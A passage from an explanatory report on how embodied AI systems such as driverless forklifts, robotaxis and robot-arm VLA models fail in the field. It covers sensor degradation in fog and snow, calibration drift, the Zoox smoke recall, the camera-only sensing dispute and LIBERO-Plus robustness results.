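# How embodied AI systems fail in the field: degraded perception, overconfident planning, misdirected commands, delay and unnoticed decline

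## How an embodied AI system works and five ways it fails

An embodied AI system is a machine whose AI senses the physical world, acts on it, and senses the result in a continuous loop. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, robot arms and driverless forklifts. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics in the 1940s and to Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed in the late 1960s. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four later stages in the software: hand-written rules in the 1980s and 1990s, then learned components inside hand-built control systems, then networks that map sensor readings directly to actions, and, in the 2020s, systems that use large language and image models to interpret instructions and plan.

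Early machines behaved predictably because engineers kept both the task and the surroundings fixed. Current ones work in streets, homes and busy warehouses, where nobody can list every condition in advance. Five failures recur there: perception becomes less reliable, planners act on weak evidence, instructions produce the wrong movement, decisions arrive too late, and performance declines without an alert.

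### One cycle of a warehouse robot

Suppose a worker tells a driverless forklift to fetch a pallet from bay 14. The forklift's cameras record images, its lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and counters on its wheels record how far each wheel has turned. No single reading gives the pallet's position, so the software then combines them to estimate where the forklift is, where the pallet is and at what angle, and which people and shelves are nearby.

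The planner uses this estimate and the worker's instruction to work out a route, an approach angle and a height for the forks. A controller converts the plan into motor commands, such as wheel speeds and a steering angle, and issues new ones many times a second. After the forklift moves a little, the sensors take new readings, the software updates its estimate, and the cycle repeats. If a wheel slips on a wet patch, the measured position differs from the expected one, and the next commands can correct the error.

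This correction is part of what makes the system embodied. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on the field, includes feedback in its definition, so an image recogniser or a simulator alone does not qualify. The cycle's weakness is that every stage after sensing relies on the estimate, and the planner has no other information about the warehouse. If the estimate places the pallet ten centimetres too far left, the forks will hit the wood even if the planner and controller work perfectly.

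### Separate modules and single networks

The traditional way to build this cycle is as a chain of separate programs, or modules, for perception, planning and control. Engineers can test each module alone and inspect the data passed between them. Problems tend to arise where the modules connect. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026), a paper on reusable robot software, lists inconsistent coordinate frames, drifting timestamps, and collision models that become outdated because perception lags behind events. For example, if the forklift's perception module reports the pallet's position relative to the camera, but the planner interprets it as relative to the forks, the forks will miss even though each program works correctly on its own. According to Ma and colleagues, perception, planning and control modules also rarely pass on uncertainty explicitly, so the planner can receive a guess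 with nothing to distinguish it from a measurement.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model replaces most of the chain with one neural network, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start from a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the general form, which in simplified notation is

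π(A | o), with o = (I, ℓ, q) and A = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).

Here π is the policy, the rule or network that maps what a machine observes to what it does. The observation o consists of the camera images I, the instruction ℓ, and the robot's joint readings q. Given o, the policy assigns probabilities to possible sequences of movements A. Such a sequence is an action chunk, a series of n movements that the model produces in one computation and the robot then carries out.

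Models output movements in chunks largely because the networks are slow. A typical VLA model runs a few times a second, while a robot needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly. If n is 50 and the robot carries out 50 movements a second, one computation covers a full second of motion. According to Kadam and Parsa, chunking also reduces the build-up of small errors. But unless the system recomputes earlier, the last movement in a chunk is based on an observation that is by then a second old. Most VLA models also receive only the current observation, so when a passing cart hides the pallet, the pallet disappears from the model's input.

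Many systems fall between these designs. In a hierarchical system, a large model writes a short subtask, such as "lift the pallet", and a separately trained network carries it out. People can read the subtask, which helps with diagnosis. But the large model runs infrequently, so its mistakes persist. *CREATE* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers injected random bit errors into a language-model planner. Success rates fell sharply at around two errors per hundred million bits, partly because each call to the planner guided many steps, so one misleading instruction led to a long run of wrong or irrelevant actions.

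Researchers have also begun to control robots with general-purpose models that have no robot-specific training. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write numerical movement commands as text, look at the result, and write the next one. This arrangement keeps the sense-plan-act cycle but puts nearly all of it inside one model. The team analysed the model's performance on 12 benchmarks, most of which involved robot arms handling objects.

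### What a success rate measures

Developers compare these designs mainly by success rate. *Physical AI* defines it as valid completed tasks divided by all attempted tasks, including aborted ones, with any human assistance reported separately.

The success rate does not reflect how the successes came about. In Du and colleagues' experiments, 49.8% of successful episodes contained at least one failed action that the model went on to correct. Episodes without a failed action succeeded 75.1% of the time, and those with one or two succeeded 40.3% of the time. These figures call for some caution because GPT-6 Astra itself labelled whether each action had worked. Its labels matched the initial human labels for 79% of a 400-action sample, and when the human annotators reviewed the disagreements, they accepted most of the model's labels. Even with some labelling error, a robot that often makes mistakes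 and corrects them can have the same success rate as one that rarely makes them.

Human help can go unnoticed in the same way. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) reviewed published reports on nine groups of robot-learning methods and could not find counts of safety stops, human interventions or recoveries for seven of them. If a forklift completes 95% of its jobs, a buyer cannot tell from that success rate whether it works unattended or an attendant frees it twice an hour.

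### Where the five failures enter the cycle

*Perception drift* starts at the sensing stage, when perception becomes less reliable after deployment as light, weather, dirt, wear or sensor position changes. For example, dust might build up on the forklift's camera until the edge of the pallet is hard to tell from the floor.

*Overconfident planning* means acting on weak evidence as though it were strong. The forklift might detect one corner of a pallet behind a stack of boxes and plan a full-speed approach as if it had measured the whole pallet.

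*Command misbinding* occurs when the system matches a correct or reasonable instruction to the wrong object, skill, parameter or motor command. For example, a worker asks for the pallet beside the loading door, and the forklift lifts the one behind it.

*Delay* can enter at any stage and adds up around the cycle. The main measure is inference delay, the time from capturing an observation to having the action computed from it, including any network time. When this delay is too long, the forklift steers around where a pedestrian was half a second ago.

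*Silent degradation* is noticeable only over many cycles. The system keeps running while its performance falls, with no alert or one that comes too late. As the forklift's brakes wear, its stopping distance might grow by a few centimetres a month while every job still counts as a success. The usual remedy is a runtime monitor, a separate process that checks during operation whether the system still works as assumed. The monitor needs a fallback to trigger, such as slowing, stopping or handing over to a person.

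"Command misbinding" is an umbrella term, not an established one, for errors that engineers normally name separately. In a language grounding error, the system connects the words of an instruction to the wrong thing in the scene. In an interface error, two pieces of software interpret the same value differently, as when one sends metres and the other reads centimetres. In a mode error, a person or program issues a command suited to one control mode while the machine is in another. The nearest published wordings cover only grounding errors. *InstructMove* (2026) refers to unreliable "referent binding" and *FIT-MAC* (2026) to "incorrect target rebinding", both when discussing robots that grasp the wrong object. The umbrella term is useful because these errors look alike from outside, with the machine smoothly and competently making a movement that nobody asked for. Their causes differ, though,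 so a better language model will not fix a mismatch of units.

### Why physical action raises the stakes

When an automated forklift makes a mistake, it has already moved, whereas a chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until somebody acts on it. The forklift's surroundings also keep changing while its software computes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a robot that checks that a corridor is clear, then sets off down it after a person has walked in. The robot's observation was correct when it was made but out of date by the time the robot moved. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Checking again just before moving shortens the gap, but the corridor can also change during the movement.

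Some results are also permanent. A researcher can restart a simulation from a saved state, but a chemical spill or a damaged part may be impossible to clean up or repair. *Physical AI* says that physical systems generally lack "an exact, inexpensive reset mechanism". A planner therefore has to consider both whether an action is likely to work and whether the machine could recover from it. This is hard because the same action can have very different results in different physical states. A braking command that stops a loaded forklift on dry concrete may not stop it on a wet ramp.

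Finally, an error changes what the machine observes next. Yang and colleagues work through a hypothetical case:

1. A knock shifts the camera mount of a mobile robot, so an obstacle appears farther from the planned path than it is.
2. The planner chooses a route with too little clearance.
3. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, and the mistaken estimate is now the only one available.
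4. A collision monitor that relies on the same estimate approves the route.

A proximity sensor on a different mount could interrupt this sequence if it covers the right area and reacts while there is still room to stop.

Policies that learn by imitating human demonstrations face a related problem. One slip takes the robot into a situation the demonstrations never covered, its next action is more likely to be wrong, and the errors tend to compound until the attempt fails. However, Du and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra eventually recovered from 57.7% of its failed actions, but from only about a third of those that involved fine alignment.

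### Distribution shift and the operational design domain

The demonstration problem is a special case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Suppose a forklift succeeds in 99% of its jobs in daylight and 60% at dusk. In a summer trial with 95% of jobs in daylight and the rest at dusk, its success rate is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 97%. In winter, with half the jobs at dusk, the same forklift succeeds in about 80%. The trial result was accurate for the summer mix of conditions but did not represent winter use. If the test data have the same gaps as the training data, developers may not discover the weakness until deployment.

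One response is to restrict the machine to its operational design domain, the stated conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which it is designed to work. The term comes from road vehicles, where the standard SAE J3016 defines it. Safety guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect when those conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either on its own or by handing control to a driver. Draft UN rules, which the law firm Sidley summarised in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and the other road users they expected. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving, a website on vehicle automation.

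Distribution shift can occur even within a system's stated operational design domain. A forklift's domain might be "indoors, on a level floor, with the lights on." A warehouse still fits that description after a supplier switches to a reflective wrapping that appears nowhere in the forklift's training images.

### Other ways to divide the same failures

Published surveys classify failures differently, and their categories match the five failures in this section only roughly. Yang and colleagues sort failures into six causes. The software causes are latency and fragmented interfaces, where components do not fit together or all rely on one faulty part. The surroundings add uncertainty, since conditions change and sensors miss things. Hardware breaks or degrades with use. The last two causes are human, namely mistakes by operators and their organisations, and deliberate attacks. Yang and colleagues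 also follow defects through a system's life, from design to decommissioning. *Physical AI* instead sorts failures by the layer of the system in which they appear, such as sensors, computing hardware, real-time software, or models and planning.

| Failure | Causes in Yang and colleagues | Layers in *Physical AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Perception drift | Changing conditions; hardware degradation | Sensors |
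| Overconfident planning | Uncertainty | Models and planning |
| Command misbinding | Fragmented interfaces; human factors | Models and planning, or a boundary between layers |
| Delay | Latency | Real-time software; computing hardware |
| Silent degradation | Hardware degradation; human and organisational factors | Any layer |

The five-part division follows the working cycle, which makes it easier to see how one failure leads to another. It leaves out deliberate attacks and plain mechanical breakdowns such as a snapped axle. Its categories also overlap. For example, the robot with the shifted camera has perception drift, and its planner then relies too heavily on the faulty estimate. A list of causes suits an investigator who wants to know whom to call, and a list of layers suits an engineer deciding what to test.

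## How light, weather, dirt and wear degrade sensors

Perception drift begins at the sensor. Cameras, lidars and radars convert light or radio waves into numbers, and weather, dirt and wear change how much of the signal arrives, what else mixes with it, or which way the sensor points. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts these faults by origin: damaged or ageing hardware, the environment, lost sensor calibration, software errors, and combinations of them. The origin largely determines the remedy. Fog clears on its own, but a scratched lens must be replaced. Car-industry standards also separate parts that malfunction (ISO 26262) from parts that work as designed but cannot cope with the conditions (ISO 21448).

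### Glare, darkness and motion blur in cameras

Each pixel in a camera can collect only a limited amount of light in one exposure. The camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light it can record in one exposure. Suppose that ratio is 1,000 to 1, and a low sun makes the scene span 100,000 to 1. If the exposure is short enough to keep detail in the sky, a pedestrian in the shade appears black, and if it is long enough to show the pedestrian, the sunlit road turns white. Many car cameras merge a short and a long exposure to cover the whole span, but a moving cyclist is in a different place in each. Direct sun also scatters inside the lens and spreads a haze over other parts of the image. Dust and scratches on the glass make the haze worse.

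Darkness makes camera images noisy because light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. That variation is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons but 10% at 100, enough to hide the outline of a dark coat against a dark hedge. Amplifying the signal amplifies this noise equally.

A longer exposure collects more photons but increases motion blur. If a cyclist crosses ten metres ahead at 5 metres a second, a 20-millisecond exposure smears the cyclist over 10 centimetres, or ten pixels in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. With the same settings, a camera on a robot's wrist moving at only 0.5 metres a second smears a cup half a metre away over 20 pixels, because the cup is much closer.

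### How fog weakens a lidar pulse

A lidar gets each distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, give the power of the echo from a surface at distance R. Leaving out the constants that belong to the sensor, it is

P(R) ∝ β · exp(−2αR) / R².

β is the reflectivity of the surface. Dividing by R² accounts for the reflected light spreading out on its way back, which happens in clear air too. The exponential term accounts for the fog. Its coefficient α measures how much light the droplets absorb or scatter per metre, and α is multiplied by 2 because the pulse crosses the fog twice.

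Weather services report visibility, V, instead of α. Visibility is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object falls to a small threshold, often 2%. Setting exp(−αV) = 0.02 gives α ≈ 3.9/V, so at a visibility of 100 metres, α is 0.039 per metre. For a car 50 metres away, 2αR = 2 × 0.039 × 50 = 3.9, and exp(−3.9) is about 0.02, so fog leaves about 2% of the clear-air echo. But *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) defines visibility at 5% contrast, which gives α ≈ 3.0/V and leaves 5% of the echo in the same example. Light travelling from the car to a camera crosses the fog only once, so by the 2% definition about 14% of the car's contrast remains in the camera image.

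A stronger laser helps less than one might expect. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021), a paper on simulating lidar in bad weather, gives the maximum detectable range as

R_max = ln(SNR) / (2α),

where SNR is the ratio of reflected power to noise. Since the range grows only with the logarithm of the power, doubling the laser's power at 100 metres' visibility adds about 9 metres, and less once the spreading of the light comes into the sum. Manufacturers have little room to do even that. As Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, point out, car lidars usually work near the limit that eye-safety rules allow.

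Fog also adds false echoes because droplets close to the sensor reflect part of the pulse back, an effect called backscatter. Bijelic and colleagues tested four lidars in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, and recorded a cloud of false points around the sensors.

In the same chamber, Li and colleagues made fog with a visibility of 10 metres and let it thin while a lidar measured the distance to several targets. The lidar gave a correct distance to a dark board 15 metres away, which reflected 5% of the light, only once visibility had reached 77 metres. By the 2% definition, about 22% of the board's clear-air echo remained at that visibility. The manufacturer rated this lidar at 200 metres for a surface reflecting 80%, so the weakened echo should still have been strong enough to register. Backscatter from the fog more likely caused the errors, because the lidar was set to report only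 the strongest echo of each pulse and gave distances far shorter than 15 metres until the fog thinned.

Detection in these tests depended heavily on reflectivity. The lidar detected two traffic signs at 15 metres when visibility was only 15 metres, because road signs reflect light back towards its source. A car's tyres and windows appeared last. Wet surfaces reflect less diffusely than dry ones, so rain and fog reduce the light that targets return to the sensor as well as reducing visibility through the air.

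Some settings help. Each pulse can produce several echoes, and Bijelic and colleagues found that keeping the last echo matched the clear-weather scene better than keeping the strongest. But when visibility was below 40 metres, all four lidars stopped detecting a bright board at distances well short of 25 metres, and the board's wetness probably improved their results. These sensors date from the 2010s, and newer ones may do better, but the exponential loss applies to them too.

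### What radar gains and loses

Fog hardly affects radar. According to Panwar and colleagues, a 77-gigahertz car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, while fog droplets measure 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, far too small to scatter the waves much.

Radar's long wavelength limits its angular resolution. The smallest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.04 radians, or 2.3°, which spans 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. At that distance, two pedestrians walking side by side may merge into one blob, while a lidar with a horizontal resolution of 0.2° places a point every 17 centimetres.

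Radar waves also bounce off smooth surfaces. If part of the echo from a van reaches the radar by way of a metal guardrail, it travels farther than the direct echo. The radar calculates position as if every echo travelled in a straight line, so it reports a second van farther away, in the direction of the guardrail. Engineers call these false objects ghosts and the effect multipath reflection. Possenti and colleagues also list other weaknesses, including films of water or dust on the radar's cover and interference from other radars.

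### Measured losses in fog, rain and snow

It is hard to measure how much weather harms detection because traffic, light and road change along with the weather. Panwar and colleagues avoided this problem by rendering the same simulated drives in clear air and in fog with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, so that only the fog differed. On each version they ran YOLOv8, a standard camera detector, which had been trained on clear images. Its average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the labelled vehicles and reports fewer that are not there, fell from 0.692 in clear air to 0.561, 0.459 and 0.272 as the fog thickened.

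They also trained a separate detector on each fog level. The one trained on the densest fog scored 0.647 in it, nearly as high as the original detector in clear air. So most of the loss came from distribution shift, and a smaller part from information that the fog had destroyed. Robot-arm policies also fail more often on altered images, even when the camera works perfectly. The fog result is probably optimistic for real roads, because the simulated fog hid distracting backgrounds and the test counted only vehicles within 100 metres. Using software to remove the fog before detection recovered much less, and the best score in the densest fog was 0.438.

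Tests in real weather give worse results for lidar. In *RADE-Net*, Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on K-Radar, about 35,000 frames recorded simultaneously by a camera, a lidar and a radar on real drives. The test covered cars up to 72 metres ahead and 6.4 metres to either side, and detectors were scored by average precision, out of 100. Several of the researchers work at Infineon, which makes radar chips, and RADE-Net is the team's radar-only detector.

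| Sensors (detector) | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (TED-S) | 74.3 | 45.7 | 53.6 | 44.8 | 36.7 |
| Camera and lidar (TED-M) | 77.2 | 47.4 | 54.3 | 45.2 | 36.3 |
| Camera and radar (EchoFusion) | 51.5 | 55.0 | 43.2 | 14.2 | 40.2 |
| Camera and radar (DPFT) | 55.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| Radar (RADE-Net) | 60.7 | 85.4 | 55.4 | 63.6 | 67.6 |

Detectors with lidar score well above radar detectors in normal weather, but their scores fall by about half in heavy snow. Radar performance holds up, but only for large objects. When Leitgeb and colleagues trained RADE-Net on all kinds of road user, it scored 56.8 for cars, 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles. They attribute the low scores to weak reflections, artefacts from larger objects nearby, and too few examples in the data. A car that relied on this detector alone could fail to detect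 a pedestrian stepping into the road, even if it otherwise drove well in snow.

The table has no row for cameras alone, but *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) compares a camera model with two radar models, none of them trained on fog or light snow. It uses F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses objects or reports false ones. The camera model scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, while both radar models scored above 0.44 in each. Given what Panwar and colleagues found about training, a camera model trained on fog would presumably have done better.

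Comparisons within one kind of weather are more reliable than comparisons between kinds. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute radar's improvement in fog to the number of cars in the drives and their distance, not to the fog itself. The weather label is also a poor guide to what a camera could record. *RAF* (2026), a paper on combining sensors, re-sorted the 58 K-Radar drives by how much of the image the weather had blocked. The whole image was blocked in 9 drives, part of it in 28, and none of it in 21.

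In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) ran five lidar detectors on winter drives in Michigan and Canada and found that detection improved as the snow got heavier. Falling snow still harmed detection in Michigan, where filtering it out raised average precision by a mean of 6.72%. But the cars in the heavy-snow frames returned more lidar points, which outweighed the harm. Yang and Bos suspect this is because settled snow makes cars larger and less shiny, though they have not tested this. A developer who sorted the results only by snowfall might have wrongly concluded that snow doesn't impair the detectors.

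### Dirt, heat, vibration and shifted mounts

Bad weather can leave residue on a sensor after it passes. Mud on a camera lens blocks the same part of the image in every frame, hiding anything that moves behind it. Mud on a lidar's window weakens both the outgoing pulse and the returning echo. Scratches and stone chips scatter light permanently.

Sensors also wear inside the housing. Possenti and colleagues list dead pixels, worn scanning mechanisms, laser diodes that lose power, and heat that shifts the calibration of lidars and radars. A weak laser may go unnoticed for a long time. In clear air, range varies with the square root of power, so a laser that has lost 20% of its power still has about 89% of its range, and the loss matters only when something appears near the limit of the original range.

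Vibration and knocks can turn the whole sensor. The software converts each reading into a position using the stored sensor calibration, which includes the angle at which the sensor sits. If the real angle has changed by θ, a target at distance R appears sideways from its true position by

e = R · tan θ.

If a car's camera rotates by 1°, the estimated position of a target 50 metres away shifts by 0.87 metres, enough to put a cyclist in the wrong part of the lane. The same rotation of a robot arm's camera, 0.6 metres from the object, gives an error of about 1 centimetre, but the arm has much less room for error, and a centimetre is enough to make its gripper miss a thin handle. If the mount slides 5 millimetres without turning, the error is 5 millimetres at any distance, which is negligible for a car but often too much for an arm.

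Tilt can be worse than sideways rotation. A simple single-camera method estimates an object's distance from how far below the horizon it touches the road. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, an object 50 metres away touches the road 1.7° below the horizon. If the camera has tilted by 1° and the software does not correct for it, the estimate becomes 32 or 120 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. Current systems also use size, motion and learned cues, which reduce the error but do not remove its source.

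Inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration, have a small offset in their readings, called a bias, that changes with temperature and age. Software adds up the readings to estimate movement, so the error in the estimate grows over time. A gyroscope that reads 0.01° per second too high produces a heading error of 1° after 100 seconds. An accelerometer that is off by 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Satellite positioning or landmarks in the lidar data normally correct the estimate frequently. In a foggy tunnel both corrections may fail, leaving the vehicle dependent on its inertial sensors and wheel counters.

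### The Zoox smoke recall

On 20 June 2026, a driverless taxi from Amazon's Zoox came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Nobody had put out traffic cones. The empty vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a Zoox employee. Barmann (2026) clarified in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* that the employee was not driving it by remote control. Nobody was hurt, and firefighters afterwards blocked two of the three lanes with cones.

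This account comes from the recall report that Zoox filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The report covers all 105 vehicles running the software. Zoox left the field for the cause blank, even in the amended version of 16 July, and described the defect only as software that in certain situations "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". In its reply, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), NHTSA adds that this allowed the vehicle to enter an area of low visibility.

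So the public does not know whether the sensors detected the smoke too faintly or the software disregarded a clear signal. Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires, then released new software on 15 July. It changed no hardware, which suggests that its engineers thought the existing sensors could detect smoke well enough. Those sensors already include cameras, lidar, radar and thermal cameras, so having several types of sensor was not enough to keep the vehicle out.

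Zoox reported that its review found no other event of this kind. The regulator's top official had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

### Cleaning, recalibration and operating limits

Wipers, washer jets, compressed air and heated glass remove mud, water and ice cheaply and effectively, but they can't repair scratches or clear fog from the air. They also need a trigger. On a fixed schedule, a lens splashed a minute after a wash stays dirty until the next one. A dirt detector has to distinguish a muddy lens from a muddy road, and one clue is that dirt on the lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves.

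Online recalibration corrects for a shifted mount during operation. The software finds the same edges, such as a lamp post or the corner of a building, in the camera image and the lidar points, then adjusts the stored angle until they line up. This works only if the scene has such edges and the weather leaves them visible. Because the method compares one sensor with another, it can miss an error that affects both. If the camera and lidar share a bracket and it bends, the edges still line up although both sensors point the wrong way. To correct this, the software needs a further reference, such as the direction in which the car actually travels. Recalibration is easier on a robot arm because the software can use a marker at a known position.

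Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors so that a strong one can compensate for a weak one. *RAF*, for instance, weights each sensor by its estimated reliability. However, Possenti and colleagues note that such methods mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. A car with three sensors may drive for weeks after one has failed, and nobody notices until a second fails. Possenti and colleagues also found that most public datasets concentrate on weather, which leaves few examples of worn or misaligned hardware for training diagnostic software.

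Where the sensors are too weak, the remaining remedy is to narrow the operational design domain. Setting a separate limit for each hazard is not enough, because a detector that can handle light fog or dusk alone may fail when they occur together. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) therefore holds a set of road scenes fixed, varies weather and lighting together, and maps the combinations in which a given detector still meets its required score.

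A limit can also apply to speed. To stop within its sensing range R, a vehicle needs

v · t + v² / (2a) ≤ R,

where v is its speed, t the time before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With t = 0.5 seconds and a = 4 metres per second squared, a plausible value for a wet road, a range of 60 metres allows 72 kilometres an hour. If fog cuts the range to 25 metres, the limit is 44. The car must first know that its range has shrunk, and that is hard in smoke, which can go from thin to opaque within a few metres.

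### The dispute over camera-only sensing

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras for automated driving. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued on X in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because when their readings conflict with the cameras' the software has to choose which to use. He has also often pointed out that people drive by sight.

The point about ambiguity has some merit. Suppose a camera and a radar each report an obstacle that is not there once every 1,000 kilometres. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will brake unnecessarily about twice as often as a car with one sensor. A car that brakes only when both agree will miss every real obstacle that either sensor misses. Weighting the sensors by reliability helps only if the weights are right. In the K-Radar results for sleet, the camera-and-radar detector EchoFusion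 scored 14.2, while an older radar-only detector scored 41.5. The two have different designs, so the camera may not be the cause of the lower score. If it was, the example does little to support relying on cameras, the sensor that Tesla kept.

Mixing sensor types helps most when the sensors fail at different times. Suppose two sensors each miss an obstacle 2% of the time. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss it 0.04% of the time. But suppose the misses happen only in fog, which is present 4% of the time, and each sensor independently fails half the time in fog. Each still misses 2% overall, but both miss together 1% of the time, 25 times as often. A second sensor with the same weakness therefore helps much less. In the table, TED-S, which doesn't use a camera, scored 36.7 in heavy snow, while TED-M, a version of the same detector that does, scored 36.3. Falling snow obscures the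 view of both cameras and lidar, so the benefit of mixing sensors comes mostly from including radar.

The benefit of adding radar is less certain. Panwar and colleagues found that adding it to a camera and lidar raised average precision at every density of simulated fog, but only from 0.655 to 0.663 in the densest. This probably underestimates the benefit, because their radar faced forwards, covered fewer than half of the labelled vehicles, and lacked a measure of echo strength that real systems use.

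Removing one of two conflicting sensors ends the disagreement, but the remaining sensor can still be wrong. In fog, a camera-only car has a washed-out image and no separate measurement to reveal a vehicle stopped ahead. It can still slow down, as a careful human driver would, if it recognises how little its cameras record. NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's software recognises this and warns the driver in time. Musk's argument is stronger in clear daylight, because the cameras then capture detail that radar lacks and many of the conflicts will come from false radar detections.

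This dispute mostly doesn't apply to robot arms, because they work indoors at short range, where fog is hardly a problem but blur, glare and a nudged camera are serious ones. A second camera helps if the first one moves, but not if the lights go out. Force sensors in the wrist and position sensors in the joints work in the dark, and they can detect that the gripper has closed on nothing even when it appears to be holding a cup in the camera image.

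## How learned robot policies respond to changed images

A robot can fail on an image that a person can easily interpret. The main problem is distribution shift, as with the camera detector in simulated fog, and the way robot arm policies learn makes them prone to it.

Imitation training adjusts a policy until its movements match the demonstrator's, and the policy learns to use whatever image features predict those movements. Suppose the same fixed camera records every demonstration of picking up a cup. The cup's position in the image then predicts the right movement as well as its position relative to the gripper does, so the policy may learn to rely on either. Both rules produce the same movements until somebody moves the camera. If the camera is a metre from the cup and turns by 5°, the cup appears about 9 centimetres to one side, and a policy that relies on image position misses it.

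An object's usual place can mislead a policy in the same way. If the butter is always on the left during training, reaching left works as well as finding the butter. An engineer could correct the stored camera angle in a system with separate modules, but not in a typical VLA model, where the angle is implicit in millions of learned weights.

### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, measured how far ten VLA models depend on such features. They started from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, and changed one aspect at a time:

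- *Camera viewpoint:* They moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it round the scene within cones of 15° to 75°, or turned it on the spot by 2° to 10°.
- *Starting pose:* They shifted the arm's joints by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, which is about 6° to 29°.
- *Light:* They varied its colour and direction, the highlights and the shadows.
- *Background:* They gave the walls, floor or table new textures.
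- *Image noise:* They added blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass, each at five strengths.
- *Layout:* They added unfamiliar objects or moved the target object.
- *Instruction:* They reworded it, which tests language more than vision.

The camera changes applied only to the fixed camera that overlooks the table. Some models also receive images from a camera on the arm's wrist, which stayed where it was.

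The table gives success rates in percent for six of the ten models. OpenVLA is an early open VLA model, and OpenVLA-OFT is a later version that outputs a whole action chunk at once.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
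| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% under camera changes and to 6.6% under changed starting poses, yet still succeeded 79.6% of the time under changed light. All ten models had their lowest score on either camera or starting pose. New light or wallpaper alters the colour of many pixels but leaves every object in its place, so a rule tied to image position still works. Moving the camera breaks that rule. A new starting pose leaves the room unchanged, but it alters the joint readings and calls for a path that no demonstration contained.

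These figures do not show what happens after a small knock to a camera mount, because the camera category gives a single rate for both 2° turns and swings that show the table from a completely different side. The result for π0 also depends on the training run. *ΔWAM* (2026), a paper on a newer robot model, lists a rerun of π0 that scored 61.0% under camera changes and 40.8% under changed starting poses. Both are large drops from its 91.3% in unchanged scenes, but far from a collapse.

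The layout results give more direct evidence that policies memorise places. Adding unfamiliar objects lowered success only slightly in five of the models, while moving the target lowered it sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the object usually stands rather than what it is. When the instruction named a different object, the arm usually still reached for the original one. However, a moved target also requires a new path, so part of the drop may reflect a limited range of movements rather than poor recognition.

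### Blacked-out cameras and the wrist view

Several models' success rates fell by only about 10 points under changed light. To find out why, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. With every camera black, success fell to nearly zero, so the models were not simply replaying a memorised movement. With only the fixed camera black, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts.

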